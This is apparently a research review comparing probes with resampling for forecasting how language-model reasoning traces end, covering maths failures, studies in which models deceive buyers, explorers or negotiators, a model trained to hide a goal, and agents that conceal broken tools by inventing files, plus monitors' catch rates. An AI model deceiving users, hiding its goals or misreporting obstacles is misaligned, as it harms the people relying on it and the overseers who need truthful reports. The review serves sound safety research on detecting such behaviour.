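The same problem can affect a probe's labels. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, 60.6% of answers to school maths problems counted as correct with a 224-token limit. With a 448-token limit, 94.2% of the answers the grader could read were correct. A probe trained on labels from the 224-token run would partly learn which answers run long.

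Temperature changes the hidden states as well as the outcomes, because the model writes different text. When *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.5, it chose its probes again on new data. For one of its two models, the best probe used a different layer.

### Errors in the probe's forecast

Once the resampled rate looks sound, comparing the probe with a text baseline is a good next check. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but differences in task format explained the whole result.

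A probe for jumps has to be compared with a model that is good at identifying them from the text. Du and colleagues give the example of a maths trace in which the model twice questions, in very similar words, whether it has made an error. The first remark didn't change the chance of reaching the trace's final answer, but the second led to a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. Language models without special training identified such steps from the text better than chance, but scored well below the maximum that sampling noise would allow. A model fine-tuned for the task came close to that maximum on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but remained far from it on those that ended in a right one. A probe that accurately located jumps in successful traces would therefore add information that these models couldn't find.

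When the probe is confident but resampling is split, it helps to test whether the probe can distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* found that its probe was well calibrated on trivia questions but distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question with an AUROC of only about 0.65. A forecast of 0.9 from such a probe may mostly mean that the model usually gets similar questions right.

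The probe may also be unsure because it reads the wrong activations, or because the model doesn't represent the information at all. The LessWrong forum post *whack a mole with a broken hammer* uses a simple method to investigate this. It trains two probes on separate halves of the data to test whether a model's hidden states encode how many login attempts have failed. The two probes agreed on only 34% of cases, which suggests that they were guessing and that the hidden states did not encode the count. If they had agreed on the same wrong count, the model might have been representing a wrong number.

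Two probes can also agree because they share a flaw, especially on examples unlike their training data. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) trained probes to tell valid from invalid reasoning, leaving out the cases that fooled the model. The probes did well on new examples of the kinds they had seen. On the omitted cases, their accuracy fell to chance or below, and accuracy well below chance means a probe is systematically wrong.

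### Three ways to get a maths problem wrong

Subhnil and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of probes and resampling on the same failures. They sampled 144,000 traces from each of two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on nearly 36,000 hard maths problems. They then resampled the traces that ended in a wrong answer, 28,699 from Qwen3-4B and 24,871 from Qwen3-8B. They divided each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens and ran eight continuations from about every second step, then 16 more from some of those steps.

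At each prefix, Subhnil and colleagues take the highest success rate measured there or at any later point in the trace. If this rate is 0.1 or less, they treat the trace as unrecoverable from that prefix. This way, a trace that does better later doesn't count as unrecoverable because of one unlucky set of continuations.

This gives three types of failure. In a capability gap, the trace is unrecoverable from the start. For example, all eight continuations might fail from the bare problem and from every later prefix. In a turning-point failure (abbreviated PIT in the paper), the trace is recoverable at first but later becomes unrecoverable. The model might set up a valid approach from which five of eight continuations succeed, then make a sign error after which none do. In a near miss, the trace stays recoverable throughout but still ends in a wrong answer. For example, three of eight continuations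 might succeed from the last prefix.

The distinction helps in choosing a fix. Another attempt would often fix a near miss, a turning-point failure calls for going back to an earlier step, and a capability gap may need a better model.

However, many traces with a turning-point failure may have deteriorated gradually rather than failed because of one bad step. The best remaining rate just before the turning point was usually already low, and it was still above 0.25 in only some traces. With eight continuations, the final crossing can be a change from one success to none.

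The length limit could also put traces in the wrong category. The original traces could run to about 16,000 tokens, but each continuation stopped at 4,096. If a problem takes 10,000 tokens to solve, no continuation from the start can finish. A trace that goes wrong early on such a problem would look like a capability gap, even if full-length attempts often succeed.

### A calibrated probe that misses most failures

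The main probe, which Subhnil and colleagues call the confidence probe, is a small transformer trained on labels that reads all the steps so far. They count a failure as missed if, at the trace's final step, the probe gives it at least a 50% chance of being correct. The table's percentages for turning-point failures and near misses are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Type of failure | Share of failures, 4B | Share of failures, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
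|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 56 | 53 | 72 | 80 |
| Turning-point failure | 39 | 38 | 71 | 81 |
| Near miss | 5 | 9 | 49 | 47 |

Forecasts can be well calibrated and still miss many failures. About 83% of the larger model's traces were correct, so giving every trace a 0.83 probability of being correct would be calibrated but would miss every failure.

The difference between the types is more surprising. At the end of a turning-point failure, at most one continuation in ten reaches the right answer, so a perfect estimator of V_t would catch nearly all of these failures. It would fail to catch some near misses, because continuations from the end of such a trace may succeed more often than not. The confidence probe shows the opposite pattern, predicting a right answer for 81% of the larger model's turning-point failures even though resampling shows almost no chance of one.

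Difficulty doesn't seem to explain why the probe misses more turning-point failures than near misses. Among the 8B model's failures whose success rate had ever been above 0.75, the probe missed 82% of turning-point failures and 48% of near misses. Subhnil and colleagues still found a gap of 12.5 percentage points after adjusting for problem difficulty, trace length, the position of the answer and the highest success rate reached. For the 4B model, the adjusted gap was only 3.7 points, below the 8-point minimum they had set in advance.

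A plausible explanation is that the probe responds to how sure the model seems. By the end of a turning-point failure, the model may have written out a wrong solution just as it would a right one. Near misses are still undecided at the end, and the model may hesitate more. Recognising that a finished derivation is wrong can require solving the problem again, which the network may not have done. Subhnil and colleagues didn't measure how often their text baseline misses each type, so the same pattern might be visible in the writing alone.

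They also trained a "combined probe" on the same hidden states. Its labels are still 1 at every step of correct traces, but for incorrect traces they are the resampled success rates. With this probe, the order of the two recoverable types reversed. When the researchers compared a random turning-point failure with a random near miss from the 8B model, the confidence probe scored the turning-point failure higher 76% of the time, and the combined probe did so 40% of the time. For the 4B model, the figures were 67% and 36%.

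Subhnil and colleagues think the labels caused the reversal, since a near miss by definition has a higher success rate at the end than a turning-point failure. But the two probes also differ in which steps they can attend to, how they weight the training examples and how long they train. Training a probe with the confidence probe's design on the new labels would have helped separate these causes, but they didn't run that experiment. Neither ordering can be taken as the model's own assessment of which failures are worse, since both come from the same hidden states.

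### Locating the turning point

If probes could find the step where a trace becomes unrecoverable, a system could go back to that step without resampling. Subhnil and colleagues counted a prediction as a hit if it fell within two steps of the measured turning point, a window of up to five steps, or at least 2,000 tokens.

The baseline uses only the length of the trace. Turning points tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model, so the baseline places the turning point at the same fraction of every trace, using a fraction fitted on other problems.

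The researchers compared three kinds of probe with this rule. The pointer probe takes the whole finished trace as input and is trained on measured turning points. The value probe is trained on resampled success rates and predicts a turning point from its estimates of them. The final-label probe is trained only on whether traces ended correctly, and its predicted turning point is the step where its forecast drops most. The table shows the percentage of hits, with a range where the researchers tried two sets of inputs.

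| Probe and test | Probe | Length rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer probe, 4B | 46 | 47 |
| Pointer probe, 4B, second set of labels | 43 | 45 |
| Value probe, 4B | 34–36 | 48 |
| Final-label probe, 4B | 30–34 | 48 |
| Value probe, 8B | 40–43 | 50 |

The pointer probe scored below the rule in all ten runs of the first test. The average gap was only 0.6 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 1.4, so the probe and the rule may be equally good. But in each run, exactly one of the two found the turning point in about a third of traces. Averaging five pointer probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one way of weighting the training data, but under the other, the gain of 1.7 points could have been due to chance.

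The value probe estimated success rates less accurately than predicting zero at every step. Its average error was 0.123 for the 4B model, compared with 0.104 for predicting zero. For the 8B model, the errors were 0.126 and 0.109.

This comparison may understate the value probe's accuracy, because a forecast of zero can have a lower absolute error than a forecast of the true average. The value probe was trained with a loss that is lowest when it predicts the average, so having a higher absolute error than a forecast of zero doesn't prove that it learned nothing. Still, an error of 0.12 is too large to be useful when the average rate is 0.10.

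A search that uses continuations did much better. It checks some of the prefixes, then narrows down the interval in which the trace becomes unrecoverable. On the 4B model, it came within two steps of the turning point in 80.4% of cases, using an average of 6.6 prefixes per trace. But it used the same stored continuations that had defined the turning points, so the search and the target shared any sampling errors. A fair comparison with the probes would search one set of continuations and score the result against a separate set.

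### Information the probes may have missed

Subhnil and colleagues think noisy labels are the main limitation of the localization test. In one check, labels based on 16 continuations agreed with a more heavily sampled reference 75% of the time, and those based on eight agreed 64% of the time. They also measured 815 of the turning-point failures twice, using two collections of continuations, and 84 changed type. If labels change this much between measurements, even a perfect method would often seem wrong. Nobody knows the highest achievable score. Estimating it, as Du and colleagues did with their noise ceiling, would make these results much easier to interpret.

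The alignment error in the hidden states is another limitation, because it moved each reading back by up to 512 tokens, which is longer than some steps. Subhnil and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with corrected positions. All their results come from one family of models working on hard maths problems.

Another of their experiments shows that a classifier can miss information that is present in its input. They trained a classifier to tell capability gaps from turning-point failures in finished traces. With the hidden states from six layers of the 8B model as input, its AUROC was 0.646, below the 0.666 of the best baseline without hidden states. They then passed the activations at those layers through transcoders, which are networks trained to re-express a layer's computation as a large number of mostly inactive features. With these features as input, the AUROC rose to 0.721. The transcoders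 add no information about the trace, so the extra signal must already have been in the activations, in a form the first classifier couldn't use.

Probes look more promising on a related question. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify the steps a model needs to reach the right answer. These probes were at least 80% accurate, while a language model reading the text reached at most 60%. The probes used activations from every layer, averaged over all the tokens in a step, whereas Subhnil and colleagues read one token and two layers.

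Nikankin and colleagues define importance by removing steps and forcing an answer, so V_t does not necessarily jump at an important step. They also chose which steps to remove using measurements from inside the model. This might favour a probe on activations, but they repeated the test with other labels as a control. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* uses importance scores based on resampling and also reports that probes can predict them.

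### Which estimate to trust

Resampling is the standard for forecasting how a trace will end, because V_t is defined by the model's own continuations. A probe trained on outcomes ideally estimates the same quantity, but it can be wrong in ways that resampling with enough restarts is not. If the two clearly differ, and the resampling used enough continuations, correct settings and a reliable way to judge outcomes, the probe's forecast of V_t is wrong.

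The probe may deserve some weight when there are few restarts. The rate-trained probes for behaviours such as refusal were about as precise as three or four restarts. If the seller's probe is as precise as four restarts and its error is independent of the sampling error, the weighted average of its estimate and the estimate from 50 restarts is (4 × 0.73 + 50 × 0.40)/54 = 0.42, so the probe barely changes the result. With only five restarts, two of them ending in concealment, the average would be 0.55.

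A probe can also be accurate about something other than the outcome, such as the forced answer or the presence of errors in the context. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), researchers inserted errors into the context that five models were reasoning from. A linear probe detected the errors with an AUROC above 0.98, but its readings didn't predict whether an error would reach the final answer.

Sometimes the label is wrong. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a model trained to have a hidden goal. When the model denied having the goal to an enterprise customer, probes flagged the denial as false almost every time, but they flagged only 2% of its denials to free users. The researchers compared the probe with other methods and, after several further tests, concluded that it was probably working correctly, because the model may not represent itself as having the goal when it talks to free users.

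Suppose the seller's probe gives concealment 0.95 and only 1 of 50 restarts conceals the leak. The probe might be responding to the subject of the conversation, so its high score isn't enough to show that the model secretly intends to deceive the buyer. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on misaligned AI, tested existing deception probes on harmless prompts. The probes often raised false alarms when the model was being openly sarcastic, rehearsing an actor's lines or translating someone else's lie.

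Claims about what a model knows need similar care. David suggested, based on an early probe, that Qwen3-8B often recognises a failing path but can't correct it. That probe may have detected little more than the problem's difficulty.

A hidden intention is worth considering only after the researcher has ruled out the causes in the table, and this explanation should then yield a distinct prediction. For example, the seller might conceal the leak only if the buyer could not inspect the truck. The researcher can add that detail to the prompt, resample, and see whether concealment becomes more common.

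## Forecasting deceptive outcomes

The car sale is one of five settings that Merrill and Srivastava built to find out when a model becomes likely to deceive. In each one, the model has information that the other party doesn't.

| Setting | The model's role | What counts as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | A player who wins by getting rid of every card | Playing a card that doesn't match the claimed rank |
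| Maze | A guide who earns more the longer an explorer stays inside | Recommending a move off the shortest path |
| Investment | An adviser paid by commission | Recommending the product with the highest commission, the lowest expected return and the highest volatility |
| Car sale | A seller who wants to close at the current price | Choosing to conceal the defect the buyer asks about |
| Job offer | A candidate who wants higher pay | Claiming to have a higher offer elsewhere |

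They ran four reasoning models in all five settings. From each starting situation they sampled several traces, and if both outcomes occurred, they kept one honest and one deceptive trace. This gave about 2,500 traces of each kind for every model and setting.

A program assigns the labels from the model's chosen action, which makes them consistent, but they don't record why the model chose it. An honest mistake in the maze counts as deception, although the model could only make one by misreading the guide's prompt, which lists the shortest directions. The labels can also miss deception, because a seller that chooses to disclose the leak but plays it down in the message counts as honest.

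Merrill and Srivastava stress that they never prompted the models to deceive. But the maze prompt sets the goal of "keeping the Explorer in the maze longer", which a guide can hardly achieve without giving bad directions, and bluffing is a normal part of the card game. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) argues that when a prompt supplies a role's objective, deceptive behaviour is not evidence that the model developed the objective itself. Sampling can also select a false statement to which the model gave a lower probability than the true one. A seller with a 10% chance of concealing the leak will conceal it in one trace out of ten on average, and Merrill and Srivastava's procedure could keep that trace as its deceptive example. The labels are therefore suitable for forecasting what a model will do, but a successful forecast is weak evidence of its motives.

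### Finding the jumps

To choose which prefixes of a deceptive trace to resample, Merrill and Srivastava first ran a binary search for the earliest prefix from which more than 50% of continuations were deceptive. The search tests the middle of the trace, then the middle of whichever half should contain the point where the share of deceptive continuations crosses 50%, and so on. If the share crosses 50% several times, the search will find one of the crossings, but not necessarily the first. After the search, they made eight more rounds of measurements, each time between the two neighboring tested prefixes with the largest rise in the share.

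They call a rise of more than 0.3 from one sentence to the next a deceptive commitment juncture, and a fall of more than 0.3 an honest one. The table gives the percentage of deceptive traces with at least one such rise, the percentage of honest traces with at least one such fall, and the average position of the first juncture as a percentage of the way through the reasoning.

| Model | Deceptive traces with a rise | Range across settings | Position | Honest traces with a fall | Position |
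|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 40.6 | 4.1–78.3 | 58 | 34.1 | 67 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.2 | 42.2–81.8 | 67 | 21.2 | 67 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 26.1 | 2.0–48.6 | 66 | 36.5 | 66 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0 | 2.2–39.1 | 57 | 71.0 | 53 |

A jump is not always a point of no return, despite the paper's title. For example, a rise in the probability of deception from 0.2 to 0.55 counts as a jump, but 45% of continuations from there would still be honest.

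Merrill and Srivastava chose these traces by how they ended. That selection by itself makes rises more common in the deceptive traces, so the percentages in the table don't apply to traces in general.

They also chose the jumps by measured size, so chance inflates some of the measurements. With 50 continuations per prefix, a true rise of 0.2 will be measured as above 0.3 about 13% of the time. Smaller changes like this are common, as roughly two thirds of the measured changes above 0.1 were below 0.2. On a flat curve near one half, noise alone would produce a false jump in about 1% of traces, which matters for the lowest rates, such as the 2.0% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B in the job offer. Sampling new continuations on both sides of each detected jump would give an unbiased estimate of its size.

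### Deceptive traces without a jump

For three of the four models, most deceptive traces had no jump. One likely reason is that deception was already probable at the prompt. If the probability of deception starts at 0.85, it can rise by only 0.15 in a deceptive trace unless it falls first, while in an honest trace it has to fall by 0.85. We would then expect few rises in deceptive traces wherever falls are common in honest ones.

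The data fit this explanation well. For GPT-OSS-20B in the job offer, 7.1% of deceptive traces had a jump, compared with 81.6% of honest ones. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in the maze, 81.8% of deceptive traces had one, compared with 1.6% of honest ones. Across all 20 combinations of model and setting, the two percentages correlate at about −0.74. The deception rate at the prompt would test the explanation directly, but Merrill and Srivastava don't report it.

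Something similar happens in reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) compares forced answers with and without a hint in the prompt. With the hint, the forced answer often matched the final answer from the start, while without it the model often remained uncertain until later. The prompt can't have completely determined the outcome in Merrill and Srivastava's situations, though, because each situation produced both outcomes.

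The probability can also rise gradually, for example from 0.1 to 0.9 in four steps of 0.2, without a jump. Or it may still be 0.6 when the reasoning ends, and the outcome is decided only when the model samples the word that names its action. Finally, the search may miss a jump in a stretch it didn't measure, especially if a later fall cancels the rise.

### Recognising a turn as it happens

Merrill and Srivastava then trained classifiers to identify the sentences that caused a jump. They trained on four settings and tested on the fifth, so a classifier couldn't succeed by learning the details of one setting. The classifiers were sets of decision trees, which can combine their inputs in more complex ways than a linear probe.

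The first kind of input was word counts, with more weight on rarer words. The second was the last layer's hidden state at the end of the sentence. The third came from attention, which gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much the network copies from it. One attention feature compares the average weight on tokens in the current sentence with the average on recent text. If these are 0.02 and 0.005, the feature is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.005) = 0.8. Other features measure how widely the attention is spread, or how far a feature has moved from its earlier values in the trace.

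The table shows the AUROC for rises in the unseen setting. The last row combines attention features with a compressed version of the hidden state.

| Input | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, current sentence | 0.482 | 0.491 | 0.544 | 0.542 |
| Word counts, whole prefix | 0.473 | 0.470 | 0.530 | 0.490 |
| Hidden state | 0.645 | 0.705 | 0.714 | 0.653 |
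| Attention | 0.673 | 0.641 | 0.729 | 0.707 |
| Attention and hidden state | 0.708 | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.728 |

The results for falls in honest traces were similar. Even with only one setting to learn from, the best combination for each model scored between 0.654 and 0.714.

These classifiers detect jumps that have just happened rather than forecast them, because their input includes the sentence that causes the jump. A forecast would have to use only the text before that sentence. It could estimate the chance of a jump, but it couldn't predict that the outcome probability would rise on average, because that probability has no predictable drift.

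Merrill and Srivastava want a system to revise a sentence that causes a jump as soon as it appears, but an AUROC of 0.755 is low for that purpose. If the scores for jumps and for ordinary sentences follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 10% of ordinary sentences would catch about 38% of jumps. Traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B average 43 sentences. In a trace of that length with one jump, the system would raise about four false alarms and would usually miss the jump.

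A probe can have this problem even when its AUROC is very high. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests a probe that detects falsification by AI agents after it has happened. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%.

### What a reader can see

Merrill and Srivastava tested how much readers can infer from the sentence where the jump occurs. For 100 examples, they showed online workers a piece of reasoning that ended either just before or just after the jump, and asked what the model would do. The majority answer was "deceptive" for 26.1% of examples before the jump and 78.7% after it, while "unclear" fell from 73.9% to 21.3%. In many cases the sentence seems to state the choice. For example, one maze trace includes the conclusion that "choosing RIGHT seems reasonable".

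In a second study, workers read the whole reasoning and marked the first sentence where the decision became clear. The paper reports 96.8% agreement with the detected jump, but this figure is based on majority votes and leaves out cases where workers saw no clear decision. In the per-model results, only about half of individual responses picked the detected sentence. Both studies used only deceptive traces with a detected jump, so they don't show how often people would see a decision in an ordinary sentence.

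Merrill and Srivastava conclude that surface text alone doesn't predict jumps in new settings, but word counts are too weak a baseline to support such a broad claim about text. Their own workers could often recognise the turn by reading it. The words that mark the turn change between settings, for example from "commission" in the investment setting to "conceal" in the car sale. A classifier trained on word counts from four settings has little chance of learning the important words in the fifth, but a language model would already have learned what they mean. A fairer baseline would be a language model fine-tuned to find jumps, like the one Du and colleagues trained on maths traces.

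A somewhat better text baseline doesn't always close the gap with probes. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses probes to identify which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B got every part of the label right 60.5% of the time, compared with 38.6% for word counts and 37.3% for sentence embeddings, which represent meaning as well as vocabulary. But neither baseline can follow a chain of reasoning as a language model can.

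Merrill and Srivastava's comparison also lacks a baseline that uses only position. Jumps tend to come late, and some attention features depend on how much text came before. For instance, attention usually spreads more widely over 60 sentences than over six. The most useful features compared the current value with the highest or lowest so far, and those extremes also depend on the number of earlier sentences. A rule based only on length was hard to beat in Subhnil and colleagues' tests.

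### Patching attention heads

To test whether the network uses the information that the classifiers detect, Merrill and Srivastava intervened on attention heads, the units within each layer that do the copying. For each jump, they took the deceptive sentence and an honest alternative that the model had written after the same prefix. While the network processed the deceptive sentence, they replaced the outputs of selected heads with those from the honest one. They measured how much this lowered the deceptive sentence's average probability per token.

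They used the card game to choose the heads, taking the smallest set they tested that at least halved this probability. The sets contained 8 to 128 heads, or 0.8% to 8.3% of each model's total. The table gives the percentage reduction from replacing the same heads in other settings. For comparison, it also gives the results of using replacements from unrelated deceptive sentences and of replacing randomly chosen heads.

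| Model | Honest replacement | Unrelated deceptive replacement | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.8 | 18.7 | 12.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 48.2 | 20.6 | 11.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 30.7 | 21.0 | 3.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.3 | 69.1 | 28.8 |

The chosen heads clearly matter more than random ones. For the two Qwen models, the honest replacement had a much larger effect than the deceptive one. For GPT-OSS-20B the two effects were similar, so most of the reduction may come from replacing the sentence's content with any other content. The measure tracks only one exact sentence, so it would not show whether the model became more likely to write a different deceptive sentence instead. A closer control would use a replacement from another deceptive sentence written after the same prefix.

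The steering experiment avoids this problem by measuring the outcome. Merrill and Srivastava took ten prefixes per setting from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, each of which ended just before a jump and already had a high deception rate. For the first 50 tokens of each continuation, they steered the selected heads by adding a vector that pointed from deceptive towards honest activations. The average deception rate fell from 63.0% to 51.9%, and the rate fell in all five settings even though the heads were selected using the card game.

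This is evidence that changing these heads can change the outcome probability, though it comes from only 50 prefixes of one model. Merrill and Srivastava call the reduction a lower bound on what stronger steering could achieve, because the model could return to deception after the first 50 tokens. But stronger steering can also damage the text, so it may not produce a larger reduction.

### Following a probe's reading over time

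A monitor could also use the whole series of probe readings from a trace. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* tests this on seven open-weight models, forecasting harmful responses and wrong maths answers but leaving deception to future work. The harmfulness labels come from another model's judgement of the final response.

The main probe passes each token's hidden states through a small network, keeps the highest value so far of each output, and converts these values into a probability. Its AUROC for harmful responses averaged 0.925 across the seven models and four kinds of training data. Probes that used only the latest token averaged 0.720, and their readings changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next.

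The gap is partly due to the training data. Much of it was text from existing datasets, sometimes inserted into a fixed template. A probe trained at the last token of such text may not work in the middle of a model's reasoning. With the models' own traces as training data, the single-token probes averaged 0.855 and the main probe 0.960.

The researchers then computed 55 features of each series of readings, such as its slope, its variance and how long it stayed high, and trained a second classifier on them. They tested 112 combinations of model, training data and test set. In the 34 where the probe's final reading had an AUROC below 0.70, the second classifier raised the AUROC by an average of 0.217. In the 49 where the final reading's AUROC was at least 0.80, the average gain was zero.

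If the final reading equalled V_t, earlier readings would add nothing, so a gain from them suggests that the final reading was a poor estimate. The second classifier also had better labels, because it learned from the models' own responses, whereas the probe learned from templates. Some probes ranked responses the wrong way round. One had an AUROC of 0.307, so reversing its scores would have given 0.693, compared with 0.802 for the second classifier.

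The text baseline here was stronger than word counts. Three language models read the reasoning and predicted whether the response would be harmful, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.88. But they had no training on the task and were given only the reasoning, while the probe was also given the user's request. The request probably helps a lot with the prediction, because the second classifier reached 0.906 with only the first 5% of the reasoning, compared with 0.944 with all of it.

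The cases most relevant to deception, in which the reasoning looked safe but the response was harmful, made up 3% to 12% of the total. At a threshold that flagged 5% of safe responses, the final reading caught 38.4% of 508 such cases and the second classifier caught 42.1%, a difference that chance could explain. These cases aren't necessarily deceptive. In one, the model planned to suggest harmless prank calls, then suggested faking an emergency.

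### Forecasts for agents

In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) forecast deception by an agent based on Qwen3-14B. They gave the agent tasks with an obstacle, such as a broken tool or a missing file, and it either reported the problem or hid it, for instance by inventing the file. Their detector uses only hidden states from before the first step that reveals whether the agent will report or hide the problem, so it can't simply recognise the deceptive act.

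The AUROC was 0.894 with all of those earlier steps and 0.904 with the last seven removed. Losing information can't help an ideal forecaster, so the small rise must come from the detector, from chance or from a change in which runs had enough steps left. A monitor also wouldn't know in advance when the revealing step was coming. When Li and colleagues counted from the start of the run instead, the average AUROC rose from 0.512 after one step to 0.800 after ten, but most detectors fell close to chance at the eleventh.

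The low score after one step suggests that the detector wasn't just recognising the task. But the score may also be low because the detector learned from averages over many steps and works badly on a single one. Li and colleagues didn't test a text baseline, though an agent's earlier actions might show where it was heading, for example if it had started looking for a substitute for the missing file.

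They also steered the agent towards honesty whenever the detector flagged a run, and deceptive outcomes fell from 50.0% to 27.0%. Of the 216 flagged runs that had ended in deception without steering, 121 became honest. But 13 of the 48 flagged runs that had been honest became deceptive. Some of the changes in both directions may therefore come from disturbing the agent, and a control with random vectors would help to estimate how many.

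### The missing comparison with resampled rates

Li and colleagues ran the agent at temperature zero and labelled each run by its ending, so they had no resampled rates to check the forecasts against. Most other recent work on deception probes is about detecting a lie after the model has told it. In one test from *Telling FIBS*, models answered a follow-up question about an earlier multiple-choice answer. On most of the larger models, one probe flagged 53% to 97% of lies and at most 7% of honest answers, but on two smaller models it flagged at least 20% of honest answers.

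No published study appears to compare a deception probe's forecasts with resampled deception rates at the same prefixes. Kortukov and colleagues made that comparison for behaviours such as refusal and siding with the user. Levy and colleagues also used repeated runs to train a forecaster, but it takes only finished traces as input. Merrill and Srivastava have deception rates for about 1.46 million prefixes but trained their classifiers only to recognise jumps, so a natural next experiment would be to train a probe on the rates.
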